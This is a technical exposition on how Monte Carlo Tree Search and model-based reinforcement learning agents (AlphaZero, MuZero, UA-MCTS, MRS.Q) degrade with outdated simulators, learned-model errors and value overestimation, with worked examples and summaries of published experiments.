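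The optimism doesn't apply to an old policy prior. Only the first step of the lookahead is the Newton step, and the later ones improve its starting point, so Bertsekas recommends examining every action at the first step and approximating only the later ones if necessary. Discarding actions at the first step, "as is often done in Monte Carlo Tree Search", can seriously harm the result. An old prior that gives the detour a probability of 0.01 has much the same effect at the root, and a search with a small budget may never simulate the detour.

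## What happens when the simulated transitions are wrong

AlphaZero with an updated simulator can correct a bad value estimate because its simulations contain the true transitions and rewards. An outdated simulator, or a learned dynamics model that no longer fits the environment, may get either wrong. Running more simulations then only makes the estimates more precise for the wrong environment. Plain MCTS has no protection against this, because its random rollouts run in the same simulator as its tree.

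### Converging on the wrong plan

If the simulator in the closed-door example still shows the door as open, going forward is worth 0.9 in simulation and the detour 0.5. The search needed about 51 simulations to choose the detour when the simulator was current and the network was old. No number of simulations is enough with the old simulator, because the simulated agent never runs into the closed door. Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem implies that the probability of plain MCTS choosing the detour falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

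A plain search with a very small budget might do slightly better. So few of its random rollouts reach the goal that its choice is close to arbitrary, and the agent will sometimes step onto the detour by chance. It seldom gets far, though. In the old simulator, carrying on from the first square of the detour is worth $0.5/0.95$, or 0.53, and returning to the door is worth $0.95\times0.9$, or 0.86, so a competent search turns the agent round.

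After each real move, the agent observes the state it has reached and starts the next search from there, so prediction errors don't accumulate from one real move to the next. This helps a lot on slippery ground. If the simulator leaves out the slipping, the agent gets pushed sideways, plans again from the new square and usually still reaches its goal, unless there is a hole beside the path. At the closed door, the agent observes only that it is still on the same square, and the next search starts from there again. Comparing the predicted square with the observed one would expose the fault after a single bump, but standard MCTS doesn't make this comparison.

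A wrong simulator can still lead to the right choice. An error that lowers every action's value equally doesn't change how the actions rank, and neither does a small error when the action gap is large. At the door, the gap is 0.025 and the simulator overrates the forward action by 0.425.

### How small errors compound

Each step of a rollout starts from the state the previous step produced. If each simulated step independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a rollout of $h$ steps is entirely correct with probability $0.98^h$, which is about 36 per cent for 50 steps.

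| Chance of error per step | Correct after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

After its first error, a simulator predicts what follows from the wrong state, even if it makes no further mistakes. A learned model's predictions also become less reliable as its own slightly wrong outputs, which it takes as its next inputs, drift further from the training data.

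How much this matters depends on when the rewards come. If every step pays the same amount, the expected share of the discounted return that comes before the first error is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a step is correct. With $p=0.98$ this is 71 per cent for a discount factor of 0.95, but only 33 per cent for 0.99. (Formal bounds on the change in value grow with the horizon for the same reason.) If the only reward is at the goal, the whole route has to be right. In the maze, a simulated route of 14 moves would be correct with probability 0.75 and one of 28 moves with probability 0.57.

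These figures apply to a change that affects every state a little, such as new friction. When the gaps in the maze move, almost every transition stays right, so a rollout contains no error unless it reaches a gap, but every rollout through an old gap is wrong. Both changes might give an average error rate of 2 per cent over the grid, but moving the gaps makes the search wrong about the step on which the route depends.

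Searching deeper reduces the damage from a poor value network but increases the damage from inaccurate transitions, because each simulated step is another chance for the simulation to diverge from the real environment.

### Three games with altered rules

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023), Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues measured how much worse MCTS plays with an outdated simulator. They changed the rules of three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. One plain MCTS agent searched with the new rules and another with the old ones. The agents differed only in their simulated transitions and in an exploration constant, which the researchers tuned separately for each.

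In Space Invaders, the agent moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at 24 aliens, each worth one point. In the altered game, the shoot action does nothing in five of the ten positions. In Freeway, the agent must cross a road without being hit, and in the altered game, standing still moves it up one row in six of the ten rows. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In the altered game, the ball passes through the paddle in two of the ten positions, which ends the game.

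In Space Invaders, the average reward was 18.4 with the current simulator and 16.3 with the outdated one, a fall of about 11 per cent. The fall is probably modest because a failed shot wastes only one move, after which the agent plans again. Errors matter more in the altered Breakout, where a single ball in the wrong place is fatal and the agent has to steer several bounces ahead to avoid it. Kohankhaki (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search and Model Uncertainty*, an earlier thesis on the same games, describes the loss in the altered Breakout as significant.

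Kohankhaki and colleagues then tried to recover the loss without repairing the simulator. Their method, uncertainty-adapted MCTS (UA-MCTS), compares the next state that the simulator predicts with the one that really follows. The squared difference between the two state vectors is the uncertainty of that transition,

$$U(s,a)=\big\lVert \hat{M}(s,a)-M(s,a)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the outdated simulator and $M$ the real environment. The search continues to use $\hat{M}$ for all its transitions, but each of its four steps now favours the transitions with low uncertainty.

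In the selection step, UA-MCTS multiplies an action's exploration bonus by $1-\alpha_a$, where

$$\alpha_a=\frac{e^{U(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{U(s,b)/\tau}}$$

and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the method reacts. Suppose there are two actions, with uncertainties of 0 and 0.2. At $\tau=0.1$ the first keeps 88 per cent of its bonus and the second only 12 per cent. At $\tau=10$ both keep about half, so the uncertainty hardly matters.

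In the expansion step, the program adds all the children of a node and then, with probability $1-\tau/10$, deletes one of them. Each child's chance of being the one deleted is proportional to its uncertainty. At $\tau=0.1$, the program deletes a child 99 per cent of the time, provided that at least one child has nonzero uncertainty. If only one does, that child is always the one deleted.

To evaluate a leaf, the program runs ten rollouts from it. Ordinary MCTS weights their results equally. UA-MCTS adds up the discounted uncertainty along each rollout and gives less weight to rollouts with a higher total. At $\tau=0.1$, two rollouts with totals of 0 and 0.2 would get weights of 88 and 12 per cent. In the backup step, UA-MCTS shrinks the values from uncertain children by a similar factor before adding them to the parent's total.

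The effect of the change to selection would fade in a very long search, because the change affects only the exploration bonus, which the average values eventually outweigh. The other three changes have a lasting effect because they alter which branches exist and what values are backed up from them.

Kohankhaki and colleagues tested UA-MCTS first with the exact uncertainty of every transition, then with a neural network that learned to estimate it during play. With the network, the agent began with ordinary MCTS in the outdated simulator, and the temperature fell from 10 to 0.1 as training data accumulated.

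| Game | Search iterations and rollout length | UA-MCTS with exact uncertainty | UA-MCTS with learned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 10 iterations, 20 steps | 23.8 out of 24, above plain MCTS with the current simulator | Still above plain MCTS with the current simulator |
| Freeway | 100 iterations, 50 steps | 0.9 out of 1, above plain MCTS with the outdated simulator | Between the outdated and the current simulator |
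| Breakout | 100 iterations, 50 steps | Nearly level with the current simulator | Above the outdated simulator, but below the result with exact uncertainty |

In Space Invaders, UA-MCTS with wrong transitions surprisingly beat a search with the right ones, because the positions where its simulator is wrong are also bad positions where the agent can't shoot. With only ten iterations per move, the search using the current simulator often failed to discover that these positions were bad, while UA-MCTS avoided them automatically. The result shows that a good hint helps when the search budget is tight, and a larger budget would probably have let the search with the current simulator catch up.

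Deleting uncertain branches worked better than reweighting their results. When each change was tested alone, the new expansion step did best in Space Invaders and Freeway. In Breakout, the new selection and expansion steps both did very well, while the changes to evaluation and backup did poorly. The learned version may have struggled in Breakout because its data gave the network little to learn from. Kohankhaki found that fewer than 20 per cent of the transitions collected in that game were distinct, compared with more than 90 per cent in the other two.

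Learning where a simulator is wrong is easier than learning what really happens. A state in the three games consists of 306, 34 or 107 numbers, whereas the uncertainty is always a single number. Kohankhaki and colleagues compared the two tasks on a small grid with two routes to the goal, one blocked by a wall that the simulator leaves out. With a linear model of the uncertainty, UA-MCTS reached the goal almost as quickly as a search with an up-to-date simulator. An ordinary search with a linear model of the transitions never found a path. Giving the transition model a hidden layer of 8 and then 16 units helped, but even the larger network didn't outperform UA-MCTS. These networks are tiny, though, so the experiment is better evidence of the relative difficulty of the two tasks than of what a modern network could learn.

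UA-MCTS can steer the search away from a door that has closed, but it can't plan through a door that has opened, because its simulator still has a wall there. If both gaps in the maze move, every route to the goal passes through squares that are still walls in the simulator, so the search can't find a plan however cautious it is. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested a case in which the only open route includes an icy square, where the agent slides one square further than the simulator predicts. UA-MCTS still reached the goal, but the slide carries the agent on to the next square, so the old plan remains nearly right.

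### Current values in an outdated simulator

Kohankhaki also used the same three games to test the reverse of updated AlphaZero, a search with a current value function and outdated transitions. Kohankhaki trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action only from real play, so errors in the simulator don't affect it. The search used the network's values for new nodes and for the states at the end of its rollouts, but still simulated transitions with the old rules.

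According to Kohankhaki's summary, MCTS that uses the outdated simulator but gets its leaf values from the DQN can do better than plain MCTS with that simulator, but not better than the DQN alone. Good leaf values made up for part of the damage. But adding search, which normally improves play, brought no benefit over taking the action that the network rated highest. Although the values were right for the states that the search evaluated, the agent's moves wouldn't always have led to those states.

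### Where MuZero's learned model is accurate

A learned dynamics model contains errors even before the environment changes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined where those errors lie. They trained 30 MuZero agents on CartPole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions to the learned model and to the real environment and compared the rewards. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the value prediction error is

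$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_k\Big|,$$

with $r_k$ the real rewards and $\hat{r}_k$ the predicted ones. This measure suits MuZero, whose hidden states don't have to resemble real states.

The first test used the policy that had collected the training data, which should be the easiest to predict. The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were ten steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Training had unrolled the model over these same lengths. So errors compound within a handful of steps, even when the policy is familiar and the environment hasn't changed.

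For the second test, He and colleagues ranked every possible action sequence of a fixed length by how likely the agent was to choose it. The sequences were eight actions long in CartPole, which has two actions and therefore 256 sequences from each state, and four actions long in the other two games. The model's error was larger on less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's policy became more deterministic and its data less varied.

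They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. A search can hardly discover a good policy if the model doesn't predict that it is good.

To see how errors in the learned model affect planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside that model. They ran the search with the trained policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action. With the uniform prior, the search worked to some extent in CartPole, though far worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior, planning improved on the prior's own choices in CartPole and Lunar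 Lander, but by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

The trained prior helps partly by keeping the search close to the agent's usual actions. This limits the search's exposure to model error, because the prior was trained to imitate the same behaviour that produced the model's data. In CartPole, after 2,000 steps of training, He and colleagues measured the prediction error along the action sequences the search simulated, and found it was smaller with the trained prior than with the uniform prior.

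None of these tests changed the environment, but they suggest why a change would harm MuZero more than AlphaZero with an updated simulator. A change in the dynamics often makes a formerly poor course of action the best one. With the updated simulator, an engineer can switch off AlphaZero's old prior and let the search explore that course of action using true transitions. In MuZero, switching off the prior sends the search into the region where the model is least accurate, while keeping it confines the search to the formerly best actions, for which the model was accurate only until the change.

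### True and learned transitions in new mazes

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero agents and then directly compared test-time search using transitions from the learned model with search using transitions from the environment's simulator. With the simulator, a MuZero agent is in effect an updated AlphaZero.

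Their test of generalisation used Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with mazes of 15 by 19 squares. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Some new mazes came from the same random generator, while another was of a different type, made by hand to look like the one in Ms. Pacman. The agents ran ten simulations per move in training, and the test raised that number into the thousands.

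| | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Budget at which reward began to fall | 125 simulations | 3,125 simulations |
| Correlation between budget and reward, familiar type of maze | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Correlation between budget and reward, different type of maze | −0.54 | +0.33 |

With the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly at first and then reduced it sharply. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop to errors compounding along longer simulated lines. The correlation is the same for both types of maze, so the unfamiliar layout can't be the main cause. Searching far beyond the training budget was enough to expose the model's errors.

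The simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even the best results levelled off well below the score of an agent trained directly on the test mazes. Reward also fell eventually with the simulator. Its transitions are correct, so they can't be the cause, which leaves the old value function and prior. A further test on the familiar tasks supports this explanation. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action, performance collapsed even with true transitions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the best value did substantially worse than following the prior without any search. The value network was unreliable for states that the trained policy would seldom visit.

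Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning can compensate for a small shift if the model is good enough, but that planning alone doesn't produce strong zero-shot generalisation (good performance in a new setting without further training). They also question whether search can help much with this, because search with a good model achieves little if the value function and policy don't generalise, and the model may not be needed if they do.

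This conclusion is fair for MuZero-style agents, but the change in Minipacman is a rather special case. The new walls are visible in the observation, and the agents had already encountered several mazes, which may have trained their networks to use the layout. A learned model would have much less information about a change in friction or weight that doesn't show on the screen, while an up-to-date simulator would include it automatically. The simulator's advantage might then be considerably larger.

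True transitions made little difference on the tasks the agents had trained for. Across seven environments, using the simulator with 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points over the ordinary MuZero agent. Using 625 simulations with the learned model lowered the median by 4.7 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with the simulator, but some of that gain came from hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

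### When the agent goes on learning

An agent that keeps training after the environment changes could in principle correct its model. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) tests, published between 2020 and 2024, measure whether agents with learned models do this efficiently. Their design comes from neuroscience experiments on whether people and animals plan with an internal model or act from habit.

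The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2, and the agent trains everywhere until it has learned to head for T1 from most places. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1. In the next phase of training, the agent starts only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, where it sees the new reward. An agent that plans well with an accurate model can then work out, without further experience, that it should go to T2 from everywhere outside the zone.

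The original LoCA tests change a reward, not a transition, so they don't measure how well a model tracks new dynamics. They do measure a skill an agent would also need if the dynamics changed. For example, an agent that discovers a closed door has to change its plans in distant rooms without walking through every room again. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), one of several follow-ups, describes LoCA as an analytical tool for this one ability, not as a benchmark of adaptation in general.

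van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, ran the first test on MuZero, using a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Their score measures how much additional training an agent needs after the local phase before it reliably heads for T2, so zero is ideal. MuZero's best score was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns no model. MuZero therefore got some use from its model but fell well short of ideal planning. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made no substantial difference.

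A simpler experiment in the same work points to one possible cause. In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. A one-step model predicts what an action does. A five-step model predicts where the agent will be after that action and four more of its own usual choices, so its predictions depend on the old policy. The one-step model scored 1.68, the two-step model 24.87 and the five-step model 34.77. Without the earlier training on the first task, the order was reversed and the five-step model learned fastest. Predicting several steps ahead can therefore speed up learning in a fixed environment but make it harder to adapt when the environment changes.

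*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and extended it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a world model from images. Neither adapted, because of how they used the replay buffer, the store of past experience that they train their models on. If the agent kept its old data, the outdated rewards of 4 mixed with the new rewards of 1, and the model kept overestimating T1. If the experimenters cleared the buffer when the environment changed, the model learned the right value for T1 but forgot the rest of the environment, including the reward at T2. Neural networks are prone to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, when new training data covers only part of what they had learned.

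Wan and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to the model's accuracy. In a grid world, a planner that updated the values of randomly chosen states adapted to the new reward. An otherwise identical planner that updated only the agent's current state did not, because during the local phase it never revised any value outside the zone. They believe this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero computes value targets only for states the agent has visited. The planner that failed to adapt earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. The planner's values had become inconsistent, and it mostly wandered back and forth between the two goals.

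*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) proposes a way to avoid choosing between stale data and forgetting. It divides the states into groups and gives each group its own model and data store. When something changes, the agent clears and retrains only the affected part and leaves the others as they were. With this arrangement, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted to local changes that the ordinary versions had failed to adapt to.

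Alver and colleagues also introduced a version of the test in which the dynamics change. The zone around T1 becomes slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2, when the reward there drops. That combination makes the change easier to notice, because their agent detects changes by looking for unusual rewards and also groups its states by reward. A door that closes without a penalty produces no unusual reward, so to notice it the agent would have to compare the next state it predicted with the one it observed, as UA-MCTS does.

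## When more search makes the error worse

Hamrick and colleagues found that their Minipacman agents eventually earned less reward as the search budget grew, even when every simulated transition was accurate. A larger search runs the value network on more states, including some whose values the network overestimates, and the search favours those states. As a result, an agent can do worse with search than by following its trained policy directly.

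### Choosing the highest of many estimates

Suppose that several actions have the same true value and that a network estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The highest estimate will then be too high on average, by about $1.5s$ with 10 actions, $2.5s$ with 100 and $3.2s$ with 1,000.

If the actions really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the search picks. The harm comes from picking actions that are slightly worse. Suppose the trained policy would take an action worth 0.5, which the network rates correctly. The search also considers alternatives worth 0.4, which the network rates with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. Each alternative has a 16 per cent chance of being rated above the better action. With ten alternatives, at least one is rated higher 82 per cent of the time, and with 100 it is practically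 certain.

A large action gap gives some protection. In their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected overestimate of the chosen option shrinks as the options' true values move apart. With two options and independent normal errors of standard deviation $s$, the chosen option's estimate is too high by $0.56s$ on average if the true values are equal, and by $0.21s$ if they are $2s$ apart.

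Real errors are correlated, which reduces the excess. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 10 looks only $0.5s$ too good and the best of 100 about $0.8s$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that some excess remains as long as the errors differ at all. If $m$ equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high. The proof holds whatever the source of the errors, and the paper lists a changing environment as one possible source.

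In the maze with the swapped gaps, the old network's errors are mostly similar within a neighbourhood. Suppose 100 leaves are split evenly among ten such regions, with identical errors inside each region and independent errors across regions. The best leaf then looks $1.5s$ too good, compared with $2.5s$ if all 100 errors were independent. Correlation therefore reduces the overestimate from maximizing, but it also makes the usual remedy, averaging, ineffective within a region. The average over a region's ten leaves still has an error of $s$, whereas independent errors would average out to about $0.3s$.

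Errors in the transitions cause a similar problem, because a planner that compares every plan in a wrong model will favour plans whose value the model overestimates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random MDPs with ten states and two actions, estimated the dynamics of each from 5 to 50 short trajectories, and planned in the estimated version. Although the true discount factor was 0.99, plans made with a lower one earned more reward in the true MDP. The best discount factor for planning rose as the data increased. Making the planner assume that some of its future actions would be random had almost the same effect. Both methods give up some performance inside the model to get plans that depend less on its errors.

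### Search that hurt despite an accurate model

In their ICML paper *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) argue that planning with learned models gives disappointing results more because of inflated values than because of compounding prediction errors. Researchers have usually blamed the prediction errors.

Their planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI) rather than MCTS. MPPI suits continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. At each step it scores 512 candidate sequences of three actions by their predicted rewards plus the value network's estimate for the final state. A few candidates come from a trained policy and the rest are random. The planner draws new random candidates around the 64 best, repeats this for six rounds, and carries out the first action of one of the best sequences.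 The environments' dynamics did not change.

Chang and colleagues begin with a case in which both the model and the value function are perfect. One of $A$ actions moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and any other action traps it for good. A planner that samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions finds one with any value with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of drawing the one sequence that has any value at least once is 63 per cent for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps. The example has little bearing on MCTS, which adds one action at a time. With a perfect value function, trying the ten actions at the root would be enough to show that only one of them has any value.

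The main experiment compares two agents with similar networks. TD-MPC2 acts by searching in its learned model. MR.Q also learns a model, but only to improve its internal representations, and acts directly from a policy network. Chang and colleagues added the same MPPI search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and tested the modified agents on 17 simulated movement tasks. The table gives some of the results. "Value error" is the average gap between the return predicted for a plan and the true return.

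| Task | MR.Q: value error | MR.Q: effect of search on score | TD-MPC2: value error | TD-MPC2: effect of search on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Dog, trot | 3.3 | −207 | 69.3 | +80 |
| Walker, run | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Dog, stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Ant | 136.9 | +166 | 538.9 | −1,901 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. On the standing humanoid, MR.Q fell from 868 points to 111, even though its value predictions were about ten times as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Model accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether search will help. However, Chang and colleagues measured these errors on states and actions from the trained agents' own behaviour. A search also scores hundreds of action sequences that the agent never carries out, and the errors on those may be much larger, as He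 and colleagues found for MuZero.

Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch in training. Each update moves an action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the action the policy network would take next. If search chooses the agent's real actions, the data may contain few examples of the policy network's choices, so overestimates of their value can go uncorrected. Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates on nearly every task, with the smallest on Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimates were generally lower, but they remained high on the five tasks where search worsened its performance.

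### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

This pattern could have another cause, so the more convincing test is to reduce the overestimates and see whether search recovers. Chang and colleagues did this with MRS.Q, a version of MR.Q that trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The search also uses the minimum of the networks' value estimates when it scores the end of a plan. Separately trained networks tend to give similar values where they had plenty of data and different values elsewhere, so taking the minimum mainly lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. MRS.Q also drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions and changes a few training settings.

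Chang and colleagues tested it on more than 50 tasks with the same settings throughout, training each agent ten times for a million steps. In the table, a Gym score of 1 matches that of TD3, an older algorithm. The other columns show raw scores divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
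| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Compared with seven other agents, MRS.Q had the highest average on three of the four sets. Its clearest gain was on the humanoids with hands, where the next best agent scored 0.44. Its lead over TD-MPC2 on the humanoids without hands was within the margin of error, and on the Control Suite it scored slightly below MR.Q without search. One training run took 53 hours instead of MR.Q's 10, mostly because of the search.

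Going back from ten value functions to two lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoids with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. This is good evidence that overestimation was the main obstacle on the first two. Planning with the average of the ten value functions, while still training with their minimum, lowered the Gym score by 0.33.

Taking the minimum of several value functions would do little to correct the error if they were all trained before the door closed. Ten such functions would each give the state in front of the closed door a value of about 0.9, so the minimum would also be about 0.9.

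### Averaging instead of maximizing

MPPI concentrates on the highest-scoring candidates, whereas AlphaZero averages the leaf values below each action. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel over a large subtree. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, assumes the best move at every level and so carries the largest errors to the root. For 100 leaves with independent errors of standard deviation $s$, the average would typically be off by $0.1s$ and the maximum by $2.5s$.

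The contrast is smaller in a real search, because PUCT sends more simulations to highly rated leaves and so gives them more weight in the average. The average also includes weak moves that the search tried and abandoned. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search (2022)* notes that averaging underestimates a node's value while taking the maximum overestimates it, and proposes a power mean as a compromise. Suppose a node has one child worth 0.9 with seven visits and another worth 0.1 with three. The average weighted by visits is 0.66 and the maximum is 0.90. A power mean with exponent 2, which squares the values before averaging and then takes the square root, gives about 0.75.

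In an unchanged environment, AlphaZero's search normally improves on its raw network. Its training depends on this improvement because the policy prior learns to imitate the search. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's strength at chess and shogi rose with thinking time, and faster than that of the leading alpha-beta programs. However, *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle (2026)* points out that improvement is not guaranteed with a small search budget.

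Larger search budgets can also reduce accuracy. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, applied AlphaZero-style search to the step-by-step reasoning of Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023. Each action adds a line of text, so the transitions are exact, and a trained value network estimates whether the solution will be correct. Between the medium and large budgets, accuracy fell from 56.7 to 53.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 84.3 to 82.9 per cent on the number puzzle Game24. The larger budgets also came with wider and deeper trees, so the number of simulations wasn't the only difference.

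The searches that gave wrong answers had concentrated most of their visits on a few actions. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced PUCT at the root with Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations evenly among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. They also changed how the search adds random noise. At the large budget, accuracy rose to 58.4 per cent on GSM8K and 85.3 per cent on Game24. Both versions used the same language model and value network, so a good part of the loss came from how the search had allocated its simulations.

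### Lookahead pathology

Averaging can also hide differences between actions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss under perfect play. When the player to move has a winning position, one move is guaranteed to preserve the win, and every other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. For each setting, they generated 500 games, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, and counted how often it chose the correct move.

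At a critical rate of 1, where all moves but one lose, more search led to worse choices regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves or the method of evaluating positions. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly when positions had many moves and the exploration constant was high. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

More search can make the error worse even when the evaluations are correct. The table shows an example with a critical rate of 1, two moves per position and an evaluation function that is always right. It covers the positions that arise after the winning move and after the losing one.

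| Further moves | Won positions after the winning move | Won positions after the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The difference between the two moves halves at each level, so a search that averages over deeper levels has less to distinguish them. Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof requires an exploration constant high enough that UCT fills the tree level by level, but in their experiments the effect often appeared at much lower constants.

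Minimax search, which takes the best move at each level instead of an average, also got worse in these games at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. A high critical rate doesn't always cause this problem, though. Of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, 40 to 50 per cent had rates above 0.9, yet chess programs get stronger with deeper search. It is still unknown whether UCT has the problem in practical applications, and Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting its performance against search budget before relying on it.

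### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

A search could treat inflated values with more caution if it kept track of how reliable each value is. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added this to AlphaZero and MuZero. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from too little training data. Their program estimates it for each leaf and backs it up alongside the value. If the rewards and transitions are exact, the uncertainty of a root action after $n$ simulations is

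$$\sigma(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{d_i}\,\sigma(\ell_i),$$

where $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is the standard deviation of the value estimate at leaf $\ell_i$ and $d_i$ is again the leaf's depth. This is deliberately an upper bound. If the errors were independent, 100 leaves with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have an average with a standard deviation of only 0.02. But the same network evaluates every leaf, so Oren and colleagues don't count on any cancelling, and the figure stays at 0.2 apart from discounting.

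The selection rule then uses $\bar{Q}(a)+\beta\,\sigma(a)$ in place of the average value. Oren and colleagues tested the method with a positive $\beta$, which sends the agent towards unfamiliar states. In Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the main reward, their agents found the reward, while ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero almost never did. AlphaZero with the new search also needed far fewer attempts to write a short program in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. They also propose using a negative $\beta$ to reduce overestimation, but didn't test it. It would lower uncertain values much as MRS.Q does.

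At the closed door, a negative $\beta$ might make the error worse. The agent passed through that state constantly in training, so the network's uncertainty there is low, but it may rarely have taken the detour. Lowering uncertain values would then reduce the detour's rating and leave the door's close to 0.9. A positive $\beta$ would make the search try the detour sooner.

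## How the size of a change limits the damage

The lookahead bound, $2\gamma^h e/(1-\gamma)$, depends on the largest error $e$ in the value estimates but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. For a network trained before the change, $e$ depends on how far the change in the dynamics has moved the true values. Pettet and colleagues prove a limit on that movement. The limit applies to exact optimal values, so a real network's training errors must be added to it.

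### Measuring a change

Pettet and colleagues compare the next-state probabilities before the change, $P_0$, with those after it, $P_t$. For each state and action they add up the absolute differences, and they assume that no total exceeds a number $\eta$:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P_t(s'\mid s,a)-P_0(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\eta\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

The total is 0 for an action whose outcome probabilities haven't changed and 2 for an action whose new outcomes were all impossible before. Half the total is the share of probability that has moved between outcomes. Earlier work by Lecarpentier and Rachelson limited how fast the dynamics could drift, which excludes sudden changes. A limit on the overall difference allows sudden changes as well.

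In their Frozen Lake example, the agent at first always moves in the direction it chooses. After the change, it moves in that direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. The total is

$$\Big|\tfrac13-1\Big|+\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac43.$$

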